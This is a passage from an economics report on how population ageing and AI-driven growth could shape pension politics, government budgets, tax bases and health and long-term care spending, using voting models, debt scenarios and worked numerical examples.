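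Suppose again that the tax takes 1 percent of pay, or $400 from the average worker. With 0.4 retirees per worker, each adult receives $286, and workers gain if they earn less than 71 percent of the average wage. With 0.6 retirees per worker, the payment falls to $250, and only workers earning less than 63 percent of the average wage gain.

Retirees all favour the tax because they do not pay it, so a larger retired population needs fewer workers' votes to win. With 0.4 retirees per worker, the votes of the lowest-paid 30 percent of workers are enough, and with 0.6, the lowest-paid 20 percent are enough. The pivotal worker is therefore poorer, which increases their support for the tax, but they also get less back from it. If wages near the bottom are fairly equal, the pivotal worker's pay barely changes, and ageing makes them more likely to oppose the tax. Once retirees are a majority, they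 no longer need any workers' votes, and the tax rate jumps.

Razin and colleagues supported their theory with data from the United States and 12 European countries, but *Population Ageing, Economic Growth and the Composition of Government Expenditure* (Irmen, Krelifa and Kuehnel, 2025) reports that later studies conflict. Razin and colleagues' theory differs from Browning's mainly in what workers expect to get back. In Browning's account, older workers count on a larger pension of their own, whereas in Razin and colleagues' model, today's tax does not affect future benefits, so workers care only about this year's taxes and payments.

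### Pensions, public investment and the retirement age

A pension system can grow in total cost while paying less to each retiree. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2007), in *The Future of Social Security*, model candidates who seek votes from all age groups instead of only the median voter. Voters also care about things other than policy, such as ideology, so a small change in a candidate's programme shifts only some votes in each group. Both candidates therefore offer a compromise weighted by each group's size and by how readily its members switch sides.

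Workers in this model oppose pensions less strongly than retirees support them. Contributions reduce saving, which makes capital scarcer and raises the return workers will earn on their savings. Later generations bear much of the cost because they inherit less capital, but they cannot yet vote. With US figures, the model predicts that the pension contribution rate will rise from 12.4 percent of wages in 2000 to about 16 percent by mid-century. Pensions take a growing share of GDP, but the pension per retiree eventually falls.

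Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2011), in *Ageing, Government Budgets, Retirement, and Growth*, extend this approach to public investment, such as education and infrastructure. Older voters gain from pensions but will not live to see the returns on new investment. In the model, pensions crowd out public investment only if the retirement age stays fixed. In that case, pension costs rise steeply, investment falls and economic growth stays near its current rate for the rest of the century.

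If voters can also change the retirement age, it rises by about nine years between 1970 and 2080 in the average rich country, while life expectancy at 65 rises by more than 15 years. Public investment then grows slightly as a share of GDP, and by 2100 annual growth per person is about 0.35 percentage points higher. The retirement age rises even though older voters dislike working longer and have more political weight. Later retirement increases the labour supply and gives older people earnings, which eases pressure for larger pensions.

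In Irmen and colleagues' median-voter model, ageing slows growth by reducing private investment. Spending on older people rises, and the higher taxes leave households with less to invest, but productive public spending stays the same as a share of output. The two models therefore differ on whether ageing threatens public investment. Unlike the other model, Irmen and colleagues' model does not let voters choose the retirement age.

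### How AI could change the coalitions

None of these models includes AI, so we have to infer its political effects from how the models work. The table shows how the break-even age in the first example responds to one change at a time, starting from 0.4 retirees per worker and a 3 percent return on savings.

| Change | Age above which workers gain from higher contributions |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
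| Ageing raises retirees per worker to 0.6 | 46 |
| One worker in three loses their job | 46 |
| The return on savings rises to 6 percent | 48 |
| Wages and pensions grow by 1 percent a year | 35 |

Labour displacement raises the break-even age for people who still have jobs, because each extra dollar of contributions has to support more retirees. Losing a third of contributors has the same effect as ageing that raises the number of retirees per contributor from 0.4 to 0.6, while losing a tenth raises the break-even age only to between 41 and 42. But people without jobs no longer pay contributions, so if they keep their right to a flat pension, they gain from a higher contribution rate at any age. Displacement would then favour a coalition of retirees, older workers and jobless people against younger workers who still have jobs. Where pensions depend on past earnings, jobless people would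 have much less reason to join this coalition.

Support for higher pension contributions also depends on the timing of AI gains. In the life-cycle models, returns on capital rise before wages do. During that period, a worker can do better by saving privately than by paying into a pay-as-you-go scheme, so people in their forties become less likely to support higher contributions. If wages later grow faster and pensions rise with them, younger workers should support higher contributions again.

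The model in *The Future of Social Security* offers a more direct, though still rough, guide to what happens when the capital share rises. Its equilibrium contribution rate is

[ω(1 − α) − ν(1 + αβ)α] / [(1 − α)(ω + ν(1 + αβ))]

Here α is the capital share, ν is the number of workers per retiree, β measures patience and ω is the political weight of an old voter relative to a young one. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt set α at about 28 percent. Raising it by ten percentage points, the increase in Benzell and colleagues' "accelerating" scenario, cuts the contribution rate under mid-century demographics from 16 percent to about 1 percent. The old still receive close to 40 percent of national output, because higher capital income replaces almost all of their pensions.

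That result depends on retired people owning all the capital, in equal amounts. In reality, retirees own very different amounts, and many live mainly on public pensions. If capital's share of income rose, wealthy retirees would depend less on the state, but those without assets would gain little. Older voters could then become less politically united, and retirees without assets might find more in common with low-paid workers.

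Taxing capital would probably deepen this split. Suppose a tax on capital income, instead of wages, pays for the extra $1,000 per retiree, and retirees own half of the taxed capital. The average retiree pays $500 in tax and gains $500 overall, but one with more than twice the average retiree's capital loses money. A young worker with no savings pays nothing for now. Retirees and workers with few assets would therefore be likely to support the transfer, while wealthy older owners would be likely to oppose it.

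Standard models can easily leave out this coalition. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt note that when everyone in a cohort is alike, taxing older people's capital is a close substitute for paying them smaller pensions, so politicians don't need a separate capital tax. They add that this may not hold when people of the same age differ in wealth.

Mass joblessness would create a second large group that depends on transfers, alongside retirees. With 40 retirees for every 100 people of working age, the two groups make up half of all adults once 30 percent of the working-age group has no job. With 60 retirees per 100, the threshold is 20 percent. By Razin and colleagues' logic, employed people would resist higher taxes more strongly as the two groups' combined share approaches half, and would lose the power to block them once it passes half.

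Retirees and jobless people would not necessarily vote together, however. Both might support a universal basic income paid on top of existing pensions, but they would be rivals if it replaced part of the pension or competed with pensions for the same revenue. A generous basic income could also weaken support for pensions, because low-income young people in Conde-Ruiz and Galasso's model support pensions partly for the redistribution they provide. Jobless people would also have fewer occupational concerns and more free time, which Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin believe make retirees politically effective. But their status is less stable than that of retirees, and they may vote with their former colleagues if they hope to return to work.

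### Family ties, party loyalty, turnout and constitutional limits

Most of these models, though not Tabellini's, assume that people care only about their own income. But grandparents may support spending on schools, and workers may support pensions that spare them from helping their parents. If AI makes it harder for young people to find work, retired parents who support them will bear some of the loss. Bacelar and Antunes propose simulations that include such family ties, along with differences in income and turnout within each age group.

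Party loyalty could reduce older people's influence. In models where candidates compete for votes across the electorate, the most powerful groups are those whose members readily switch sides over policy. Party choice becomes more stable with age, according to *Ageing and the economy* (Vlandas, McArthur and Ganslmeier, 2021), a review of nearly 150 studies. A party that can count on its older supporters has less reason to offer them higher pensions. But older voters may be more willing to switch over pensions than over other issues, so their general loyalty does not necessarily reduce their influence over pensions.

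Higher turnout among the old strengthens support for pensions in a way that ageing itself does not. Vlandas and colleagues report that turnout rises with age before declining among the very old. If 80 percent of retirees and 60 percent of workers vote, 0.4 retirees per worker becomes 0.53 retired voters per working voter. The median voter's age rises from about 51 to between 54 and 55, but the break-even age stays at 40 because the number of contributors has not changed. The share of voters who gain from higher contributions therefore rises from 68 to 71 percent.

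Most of the models also let the winning side choose any affordable tax rate. In practice, constitutions can require more than a simple majority, limit public borrowing or protect pension rights that people have already earned. A borrowing limit would force voters to choose sooner between higher taxes and smaller benefits. Legal protection for pensions would strengthen Browning's argument, because a 45-year-old could be more confident of receiving the larger pension. With that protection, a later majority would also find it harder to redirect money from pensions to younger people who lose work to AI.

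## Budget projections: pensions, debt and the tax base under AI growth

Pensions change automatically each year under an indexation rule set in law, which raises benefits with prices, wages or a mixture of the two until a parliament replaces it. If AI speeds up growth, this rule will largely determine how far retired people share in the gains and how much is left to reduce government debt.

### How indexation divides growth

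The United States links pensions to both wages and prices. A new retiree's Social Security benefit reflects wage growth during their career, and after that it rises only with prices. If a productivity boom raises wages, people who retire after it draw larger pensions for life, but the pensions of those who had already retired buy no more than before.

Suppose a new pension equals 40 percent of the average wage and retirement lasts 20 years, with 40 retirees for every 100 workers. If pensions rise with wages, every retiree gets 40 percent and the contribution rate is 16 percent (0.40 × 0.4). If pensions rise only with prices, each one loses ground to wages every year. With real wage growth of g a year and equal numbers of retirees at every age, the rate becomes

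contribution rate = 0.40 × 0.4 × (1 − e^(−20g)) / (20g)

| Real wage growth | Rate if pensions follow wages | Rate if pensions follow prices | Price-indexed pension after 20 years, % of average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 14.5% | 33 |
| 2% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 27 |
| 3% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 22 |

With price indexation, faster growth cuts the required rate from 14.5 to 12.0 percent without new legislation. The whole saving comes from pensions falling relative to wages, so growth saves nothing when pensions are indexed to wages. Pensions keep their purchasing power, and later retirees start from a higher wage. But at 3 percent growth, an 85-year-old receives 22 percent of the average wage instead of 33 percent, which voters may not accept.

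The table compares economies that have grown at a steady pace for decades, so a sudden boom would take 20 years to have its full effect. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, US real wages grew by 0.9 percent a year over the past 20 years, and the official Social Security projections assume 1.8 percent for the next ten years and 1.1 percent after that. In the example, permanently raising wage growth from 0.9 to 1.8 percent would lower the contribution rate from 14.6 to 13.4 percent, and a single decade of faster growth would lower it by less.

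Job losses push the rate back up. If 6 percent of workers lose their jobs, the rate rises from 16 to 17 percent when pensions follow wages. The same job losses raise it from 12.0 to 12.8 percent when wages grow by 3 percent and pensions follow prices, which is still below the rate needed under slow growth with full employment.

### The triple lock and sustainability factors

Britain's triple lock raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, price inflation and 2.5 percent. In a steady boom, wages outpace the other two, so the pension rises with them and the cost of pensions relative to pay does not fall.

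An uneven boom would cost more. Suppose AI holds cash wages flat for five years while prices rise by 2 percent a year. The pension still rises by 2.5 percent a year, or 13 percent in total, and when wages recover it rises with them from that higher base. If it began at 40 percent of the average wage, it ends at 45 percent, and the contribution rate in the example rises from 16 to 18 percent. Workers who had gone five years without a pay rise would then pay permanently more for pensions, under a rule that politicians have been reluctant to change.

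Displacement can also distort the wage figure in the formula. If a tenth of workers earn half the average wage and all of them lose their jobs, average pay among the rest rises by 5.6 percent, even though the total wage bill falls by 5 percent. Under the triple lock, pensions would rise in line with average pay. Britain had a similar problem after the pandemic, when job losses and the return of furloughed staff pushed measured earnings growth above 8 percent, and the government suspended the earnings link for a year.

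Sweden's rule gives retirees a share of growth without this ratchet. Pensions rise each year by the growth in average incomes minus 1.6 percentage points, because the first pension already includes an advance on that much growth. Pensions therefore fall behind wages at the same rate whether the economy is growing quickly or slowly. With the numbers in the example, the contribution rate would be about 13.7 percent at any rate of growth. Sweden in fact fixes the contribution rate, and an automatic brake slows pension increases when the system's liabilities exceed its assets, so heavy job losses would reduce pensions without changing the contribution rate.

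German pensions broadly follow wages, but a sustainability factor passes a quarter of any change in the ratio of pensioners to contributors on to pensioners. If 6 percent of workers lost their jobs, pensions would fall by about 1.6 percent relative to wages, and the contribution rate would rise to 16.7 percent, rather than 17 percent without the factor. Parliament has limited this adjustment by guaranteeing a minimum pension level until 2031.

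Japan reduces each year's pension increase by the percentage decline in the number of contributors, plus 0.3 points for longer lives. It postpones this deduction when applying it would cut pensions in cash terms. If AI kept inflation very low, Japan would therefore keep postponing the deduction, even if the number of contributors was falling fast.

### Four scenarios for US federal debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how AI would affect US federal debt if Congress did not change its policies. They start from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent 30 years later. The CBO expects total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output not explained by labour and capital, to grow by 1.1 percent a year in the main business sector.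 It attributes 0.1 percentage points of that growth over the next decade to AI. The paper's scenarios add further growth to this baseline.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fewer workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | – | – | – | 175 |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth, as pay and capital income | 126 |
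| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth, as pay and capital income | About 126 |
| Capital only | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126 |

With shared growth, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years and debt is 39 percentage points lower than in the CBO projection, which offsets about half of the projected rise. If only the top fifth gains, debt is 49 points lower, because that group pays an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. Inequality therefore helps the budget in this case, though policies to reduce it could shrink that benefit.

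In the capital-only scenario, growth is twice as fast and GDP ends up 35 percent higher, but debt still falls by only 49 points. Dynan and colleagues assume the extra income is taxed at 15 percent, because the United States taxes capital income at lower rates than pay. If the top fifth received it as a mix of pay and capital income, taxed at 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 points, to below today's level.

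The 15 percent figure is rough. Half of the new income comes from investments that earn an ordinary return and is taxed at about 10 percent. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits and is taxed at about 28 percent. The average is 19 percent, from which Dynan and colleagues subtract four points for tax evasion. A straight line between their two results suggests that debt would fall by about 65 points without the evasion adjustment. It is therefore partly a coincidence that the two scenarios match at 49 points, but the penalty for taxing capital lightly is large at any plausible rate.

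The estimates also leave out most of what displacement would cost. In the third scenario, 3 million people are out of work at any one time because of AI, but other workers make up for the lost labour, so the job losses do not reduce GDP. In the fourth, AI displaces 6 percent of the labour force, which would be about 10 million people today. Neither estimate includes extra benefits for these displaced workers.

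Other American projections also find that growth would narrow the budget gap without closing it. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could reduce the deficit by about 5 percent of GDP by 2036, but that effects specific to AI, such as longer lives, could offset more than half of that reduction. An opinion column in Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, estimates that a one-point rise in productivity growth would raise an extra $834 billion in revenue in 2036, about a fifth of that year's projected deficit.

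The Yale Budget Lab models a more modest case, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the past decade. In this scenario, the deficit shrinks if displaced workers move smoothly into new jobs, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Yale's researchers also warn that faster growth tends to raise interest rates, as Fortune reported.

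Dynan and colleagues include this interest effect, without which debt in the shared-growth scenario would be another 12 points lower. The timing could be worse than they assume. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF report on an expert workshop, note that investors who expect an AI boom could push up interest rates before any growth arrives. For a government that owes 101 percent of GDP, each extra point of interest eventually costs about 1 percent of GDP a year. Japan's gross debt is more than twice its GDP, so each extra point would eventually cost it more than 2 percent of GDP a year.

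### Spending that lags behind GDP

Most of the improvement in the shared-growth scenario comes from non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP, which accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 points, and the effects of higher GDP and interest rates on existing debt account for the other 7.

Part of the 30 points comes from indexing Social Security to prices. Spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, also lags, because when the CBO models faster growth, it holds that spending unchanged for the first decade. After that, the CBO lets it rise with GDP per person plus an allowance for medical costs. Higher incomes also mean that fewer people qualify for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people on low incomes. Spending that Congress sets each year, such as on defence, research and transport, was 6.1 percent of GDP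 in 2025 and shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056.

Growth improves the budget partly because retirees fall behind workers and public services fall behind private spending. Dynan and colleagues do not give the contribution of each programme. They suspect that much of the improvement is illusory, because Congress has rarely let such gaps persist. Relative to GDP, defence spending has shown no trend for three decades, and revenue and other annually set spending have shown none for six decades. If Congress let all non-interest spending keep pace with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain, and debt would still reach about 166 percent of GDP.

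Past experience gives little support to one defence of the projections, that richer people can more easily accept higher taxes or smaller relative benefits. Dynan and colleagues point out that the median American's real income has risen by more than 50 percent in half a century, yet there is still little public support for either.

### Social Security's trust funds

Federal debt can fall while Social Security's finances get worse, because the programme can legally pay benefits only from its dedicated income and reserves. The retirement fund's reserves will run out in late 2032, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), and its income will then cover 78 percent of promised benefits. If Congress merged the retirement fund with the disability fund, the combined reserves would last until 2034, when income would cover 83 percent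 of benefits, falling to 65 percent by 2100. Medicare's hospital fund will run out in 2033.

Social Security's 75-year shortfall grew from 3.82 to 4.42 percent of taxable payroll in one year. The trustees now expect fewer births and fewer immigrants. A 2025 tax law also gave people over 65 a temporary extra deduction and reduced the income tax that retirees pay on their benefits, which goes back into the funds.

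The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) explains that the shortfall grew even though the trustees had raised their forecasts of productivity and earnings for the coming decade, a change that on its own improved the balance. Because the projections already include some faster growth, an AI boom would have to exceed that growth to improve the outlook.

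Payroll taxes supply 91 percent of the retirement fund's income, and in 2026 they apply only to the first $184,500 of a person's earnings. In the unequal-growth scenario, much of the extra pay would go to people already above that ceiling. The capital-only scenario has no extra pay to tax and 6 percent fewer workers. At 2025 levels, losing 6 percent of payroll tax revenue would cost the two funds about $79 billion a year and widen that year's $160 billion gap by half. The loss would be smaller if mainly low-paid workers lost their jobs.

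The CBO's debt projections assume that full benefits continue after the reserves are gone, which current law does not allow. Congress will have to choose by 2032 between lower benefits, higher contributions and general tax revenue. In most of these scenarios, AI would have added less than 5 percent to GDP by then.

### The cost of lost jobs and the case for earlier retirement

In *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025) ask how much extra growth would cover the cost of unemployment benefits in OECD countries if AI displacement raised unemployment by up to 20 percentage points. For each country, they multiply the rise in unemployment by the cost of benefits per percentage point, based on 2019 spending.

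A ten-point rise would cost about 2.7 percent of GDP in Germany and Belgium, 1.2 percent in Korea, 0.9 percent in Italy, 0.7 percent in Japan, 0.4 percent in the United States and 0.2 percent in Britain. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues find that an extra 1 percent of growth a year for ten years would cover even a 20-point rise in every country. An extra 0.1 percent a year would cover a rise of less than four points in Germany.

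These results look too optimistic. The calculation assumes that 1 percent more GDP raises revenue by 1 percent of GDP. If revenue grows in line with GDP, a government that collects 40 percent of GDP gains only 0.4 percent of GDP. It then needs two and a half times as much growth, and 1 percent a year no longer covers a 20-point rise in Germany or Belgium. The calculation also omits the income tax and pension contributions that jobless people stop paying. The low costs in Britain and the United States mostly reflect small benefits, so jobless people there would bear more of the loss themselves.

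Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also estimate the cost of paying $1,000 a month to 10, 50 or 100 percent of the workforce. The burden is heaviest in the OECD's poorer members, where $1,000 is a larger share of GDP per person. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal payment of $15,000 a year in the United States would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending other than defence and interest. Paying the same amount only to the 10 million people who lose work in the capital-only scenario would cost about $150 billion.

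Dynan and colleagues discuss several cheaper measures. Congress could lengthen unemployment insurance, which usually replaces about half of a worker's pay for 26 weeks, or pay for training linked to local vacancies. It could also revive wage insurance. Until 2022, this programme paid some workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. They received half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The government could also create public jobs, particularly in caring for older people and children, which needs little equipment and which many families cannot afford. To fund such programmes, Congress could raise taxes on capital or buy company shares for the public.

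Their most surprising option is earlier retirement. If AI left a permanent shortage of jobs, Congress could lower the ages for full Social Security benefits and Medicare to free up work for others. This would be a reversal, since governments have spent decades raising pension ages to contain the cost of ageing. But one purpose of Social Security in the 1930s was also to encourage older workers to leave scarce jobs.

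In the pension example, AI removes six of 100 jobs, which leaves 94 contributors to support 40 retirees at a contribution rate of 17.0 percent. If six older workers then retire early and the displaced workers take their jobs, 94 contributors support 46 retirees and the rate rises to 19.6 percent. The extra 2.6 points equal the cost of paying six jobless people a generous unemployment benefit of 40 percent of the average wage, but early retirement gives the jobs to younger workers.

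Retirement may also do less harm than unemployment to the person without work. Dynan and colleagues cite a German study in which long-term unemployed people became much more satisfied with their lives once they retired, while people who retired from a job were about as satisfied as before. However, a displaced call-centre worker may be unable to do a retiring engineer's job, and earlier retirement would be hard to reverse if the jobs came back. It would also forgo a benefit of later retirement, which in Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's model keeps ageing from crowding out public investment.

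### Payroll taxes and the falling labour share

In Benzell and colleagues' global model, a falling labour share raises payroll tax rates because pensions follow national income instead of wages. Payroll tax rates for health care also have to rise if health spending grows with GDP while the labour share falls.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive an upper limit on what a government can raise by taxing work. If α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax reduces their pay, the most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP, is

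(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, this limit is about 50 percent of GDP when the capital share is 34 percent, the US figure in Benzell and colleagues' model for 2017. It falls to 33 percent of GDP at a capital share of 60 percent, and to less than 10 percent at 90 percent. Reaching these limits would require tax rates of 75 percent or more, so actual revenue would be far lower. But revenue can shrink relative to GDP and still grow in real terms. If the limit fell from 50 to 33 percent while AI made the economy 50 percent larger, the government could raise as much from labour as before.

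The revenue lost in a shift from wages to profits would depend on the gap between the tax rates on each. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* compares an average OECD tax burden on labour of 34.9 percent with an average corporate tax rate of 20.2 percent. At those rates, moving income worth 10 percent of GDP from wages to profits would reduce revenue by about 1.5 percent of GDP. This estimate is rough because shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, which narrows the gap, while large multinationals often pay less than the official rate, which widens it.

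Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, considers the threat to the tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. Korinek and Lockwood grant that people may keep paying for goods and services made by humans. Their main proposals matter most if AI can do nearly all valuable work, a much stronger assumption than Dynan and colleagues make in their first three scenarios.

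While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely chiefly on consumption taxes because, unlike taxes on the ordinary return on capital, they do not discourage saving. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to raise all current US tax revenue, which is about a quarter of GDP. They would also tax rents (returns above what is needed to attract investment) from assets such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. A tax on AI services would fit this approach if it applied only to final customers. They would tax the ordinary return on capital only if evasion or administrative problems kept consumption taxes too low.

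A consumption tax would miss autonomous AI systems if they came to use most resources for purposes other than human consumption. For that more distant future, Korinek and Lockwood instead suggest an annual tax on AI capital of around 4 percent, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future.

Others put more weight on taxing company profits. The Windfall Trust wants the largest multinationals to pay a higher rate than smaller firms, building on the 15 percent minimum tax that more than 140 countries have negotiated through the OECD. It acknowledges that the agreement will not apply to American multinationals for now, a serious gap because many of the leading AI companies are American. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF workshop expected higher corporate taxes to replace only part of the lost labour taxes. The shortfall would be worst in countries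 that mainly buy AI services from abroad.

### Which ages pay each tax

A switch from payroll to consumption taxes would also move part of the tax burden from young to old. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth, since everything people spend comes from one or the other. Their 37.5 percent rate would reduce the purchasing power of both by about 27 percent (0.375 / 1.375). For a 25-year-old without savings, this would be almost the same as a tax on pay, but a 70-year-old who had already paid income tax on their savings would be taxed again when they spent them.

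The people in Korinek and Lockwood's model live forever and have no age, so showing the split between generations requires an example. The table shows what a worker and two retirees would pay in the first year, before wages, prices and pensions adjust. The worker earns $50,000 and spends $45,000. Each retiree has a pension of $20,000. One has no other income and spends the whole pension. The other also has $400,000 in savings, which earn $20,000 a year, and spends $50,000.

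| Tax | Worker aged 30 | Retiree with savings | Retiree without savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on pay | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% on spending | $4,500 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 25% on capital income | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

The differences are smaller over a lifetime, because the worker will eventually retire and pay the taxes that now fall on the old. People already retired when the switch happens would lose the most, because they paid payroll tax throughout their careers and would then pay the new tax as well.

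Who ends up bearing a tax also depends on how markets respond. Employers usually pass their half of a payroll tax on to workers through lower wages, so workers bear nearly all of the tax. A capital tax may lead investors to move their money abroad, leaving workers with less equipment and lower pay, which shifts part of the burden back to the 30-year-old. But an unexpected tax on the profits of companies that cannot easily leave lowers their share prices at once. Existing shareholders, many of them older, take the loss, and younger people can buy the shares more cheaply.

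Indexing pensions to prices can undo much of a consumption tax's effect on the old, because the tax raises prices and pensions then rise too. If both retirees receive an extra $2,000, the one without savings pays nothing on balance and the other pays $3,000. The government has then returned $4,000 of the $11,500 it collected from the three people in the example. The triple lock would have the same effect in a year when inflation exceeded wage growth. Where pensions follow wages alone, neither retiree gets this compensation, and the poorer one loses a tenth of their income. A government could protect the poorer retiree by giving everyone a $2,000 rebate, but if pensions also rose with prices, it would compensate both retirees twice.

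## Cost estimates: what AI does to health and long-term care spending

AI could make scans, clinical notes or overnight monitoring in care homes cheaper without reducing what a country spends on health. Wages in hands-on care rise with wages elsewhere, richer societies buy more treatment, and cheaper tests lead to more testing, which finds more conditions to treat. People who live longer also draw pensions for longer and may need more years of care.

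### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why services that depend on human time become more expensive as other work becomes more productive. Washing and dressing a frail person may take as long today as it did 40 years ago, but care homes still have to raise pay, or their staff will leave for jobs where technology has pushed wages up. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, report that labour productivity in American health care has fallen over the past few decades, and that among US service industries only education did worse.

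Suppose a country has 100 workers who each earn $40,000. Ninety make goods and ten look after older people, so care costs 10 percent of national income. AI then doubles what each of the 90 produces but changes nothing in care. If wages follow productivity, everyone earns $80,000. The care bill doubles but remains 10 percent of national income. If AI had doubled productivity in care too, five carers could have done the same work for 5 percent of national income.

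If ageing raises the need for care by half, the country needs 15 carers and spends 15 percent of its income on them, however productive other workers become. It can afford this because a worker who pays 15 percent of $80,000 keeps $68,000, up from $36,000 before AI.

This effect depends on wages rising, but in the life-cycle models profits rise first. If national income grows by 20 percent while pay stays at $40,000, the cost of ten carers falls from 10 to 8.3 percent of income, and people who lose office jobs may apply for care work. But the burden on a care scheme funded from payroll does not fall, because care still costs 10 percent of wages.

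Where governments set prices, cost pressure can lead to unfilled jobs. Japan fixes the fees for publicly insured nursing homes. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that care workers there earned 965 yen an hour in 2017, slightly above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Official projections put the shortage at 570,000 care workers by 2040.

### More treatment and longer lives

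As people get richer, they can spend more of their income on treatment because they have met their basic needs. Yet health care does not have to take an ever larger share of GDP. Cutler and Klarnet (2026) calculate that US health spending would have reached 21.2 percent of GDP in 2024 if it had followed its earlier trend. It was 18.0 percent, after the slowest 14-year period of growth relative to GDP since records began in 1960.

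Cheaper diagnosis can raise spending by leading to more tests and more treatment. Suppose a scan costs $200 and one in 20 leads to treatment costing $4,000. A thousand scans then cost $200,000, and the treatment that follows costs another $200,000. If AI halves the price of a scan and doctors order twice as many, the scans still cost $200,000. But if the extra scans lead to treatment at the same rate, treatment costs double and total spending rises from $400,000 to $600,000.

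The extra spending may be worthwhile. *The AI healthcare paradox* (2026), a report by the consultancy WTW, notes that none of the recommended cancer screenings saves money overall, but all of them cost less than $100,000 per year of healthy life gained.

The cost of longer lives depends on how healthy the extra years are. In the earlier pension example, 40 retirees for every 100 workers cost 16 percent of pay. Adding one year of life to a 20-year retirement adds two retirees and raises the cost to 16.8 percent. If people also need care in their last two years, at a cost of one average wage a year, that adds 4 percent of pay. If the extra year is healthy, care starts a year later and costs the same. If it is another year of dependence, care costs 6 percent, and the combined cost of pensions and care rises by 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

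Harris, Mehrotra and Eric So wrote that AI could detect disease earlier and leave a healthier population that needs less treatment, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Utilizing AI in Healthcare Could Impact Economy, Researchers Say* (2024). Harris and Mehrotra's later work with Overcash, however, treats longer lives as a cost to the budget.

### The estimate of 5 to 10 percent

The most widely repeated savings estimate, which Sahni and colleagues prepared for a 2022 conference, is that AI could cut US health spending by 5 to 10 percent within five years without reducing quality or access. That would save $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. About 35 percent of the saving would come from administration and the rest from medical care.

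The estimate divides the work of hospitals, doctors and insurers into areas such as scheduling operating theatres and processing claims. It then assigns each area a percentage saving and multiplies that by the area's 2019 costs. For example, hospitals spent $508 billion on medical labour, and the estimate is that tools that predict complications or prevent errors would save $15 billion to $25 billion of that.

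Few experiments existed, so the percentages come mainly from the experience of the four-person team, three of whom are McKinsey consultants. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out generative AI. But it assumes full adoption, excludes set-up costs of 1 to 1.5 times the annual saving, and ignores extra visits and higher bills.

Later publications add little independent support because AEI's *AI's Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) and Baily and Kane (2025) both cite the same estimate. Baily and Kane also describe it as a saving over five years, although the original figure is annual.

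At the current level of spending, a 5 to 10 percent cut in health spending would be worth 0.9 to 1.8 percent of GDP. That is a large but one-off reduction. If health spending otherwise grew one percentage point a year faster than GDP, its share of GDP would return to its old level within about five to ten years.

### AI scribes in use

The best evidence on AI in use concerns scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, describes two randomised trials, each at a single site. In the first trial, one scribe product cut documentation time by 9.5 percent, while the other did not. In the second, scribes reduced the total time doctors spent on electronic records, but did not reduce their work outside normal hours once the researchers excluded outliers.

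Three larger, non-randomised studies compare how clinicians' work changed after they got a scribe with how it changed among colleagues who had none or got one later. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,565 physicians at one of those centres, the University of California, San Francisco. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) uses a staggered rollout to 1,868 physicians in a six-hospital network.

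| Study | Extra visits per clinician | Extra billing per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 0.49 a week | $167 a month |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 0.80 a week | $254 a month |
| Aslim and colleagues | 5 to 6 a month | About 20% more billed work |

In the five-centre study, scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Most clinicians in the first two studies chose whether to use a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may be overrepresented. The 20 percent result stands out, but it comes from a single network and relies partly on data from Abridge, the company that makes the scribe.

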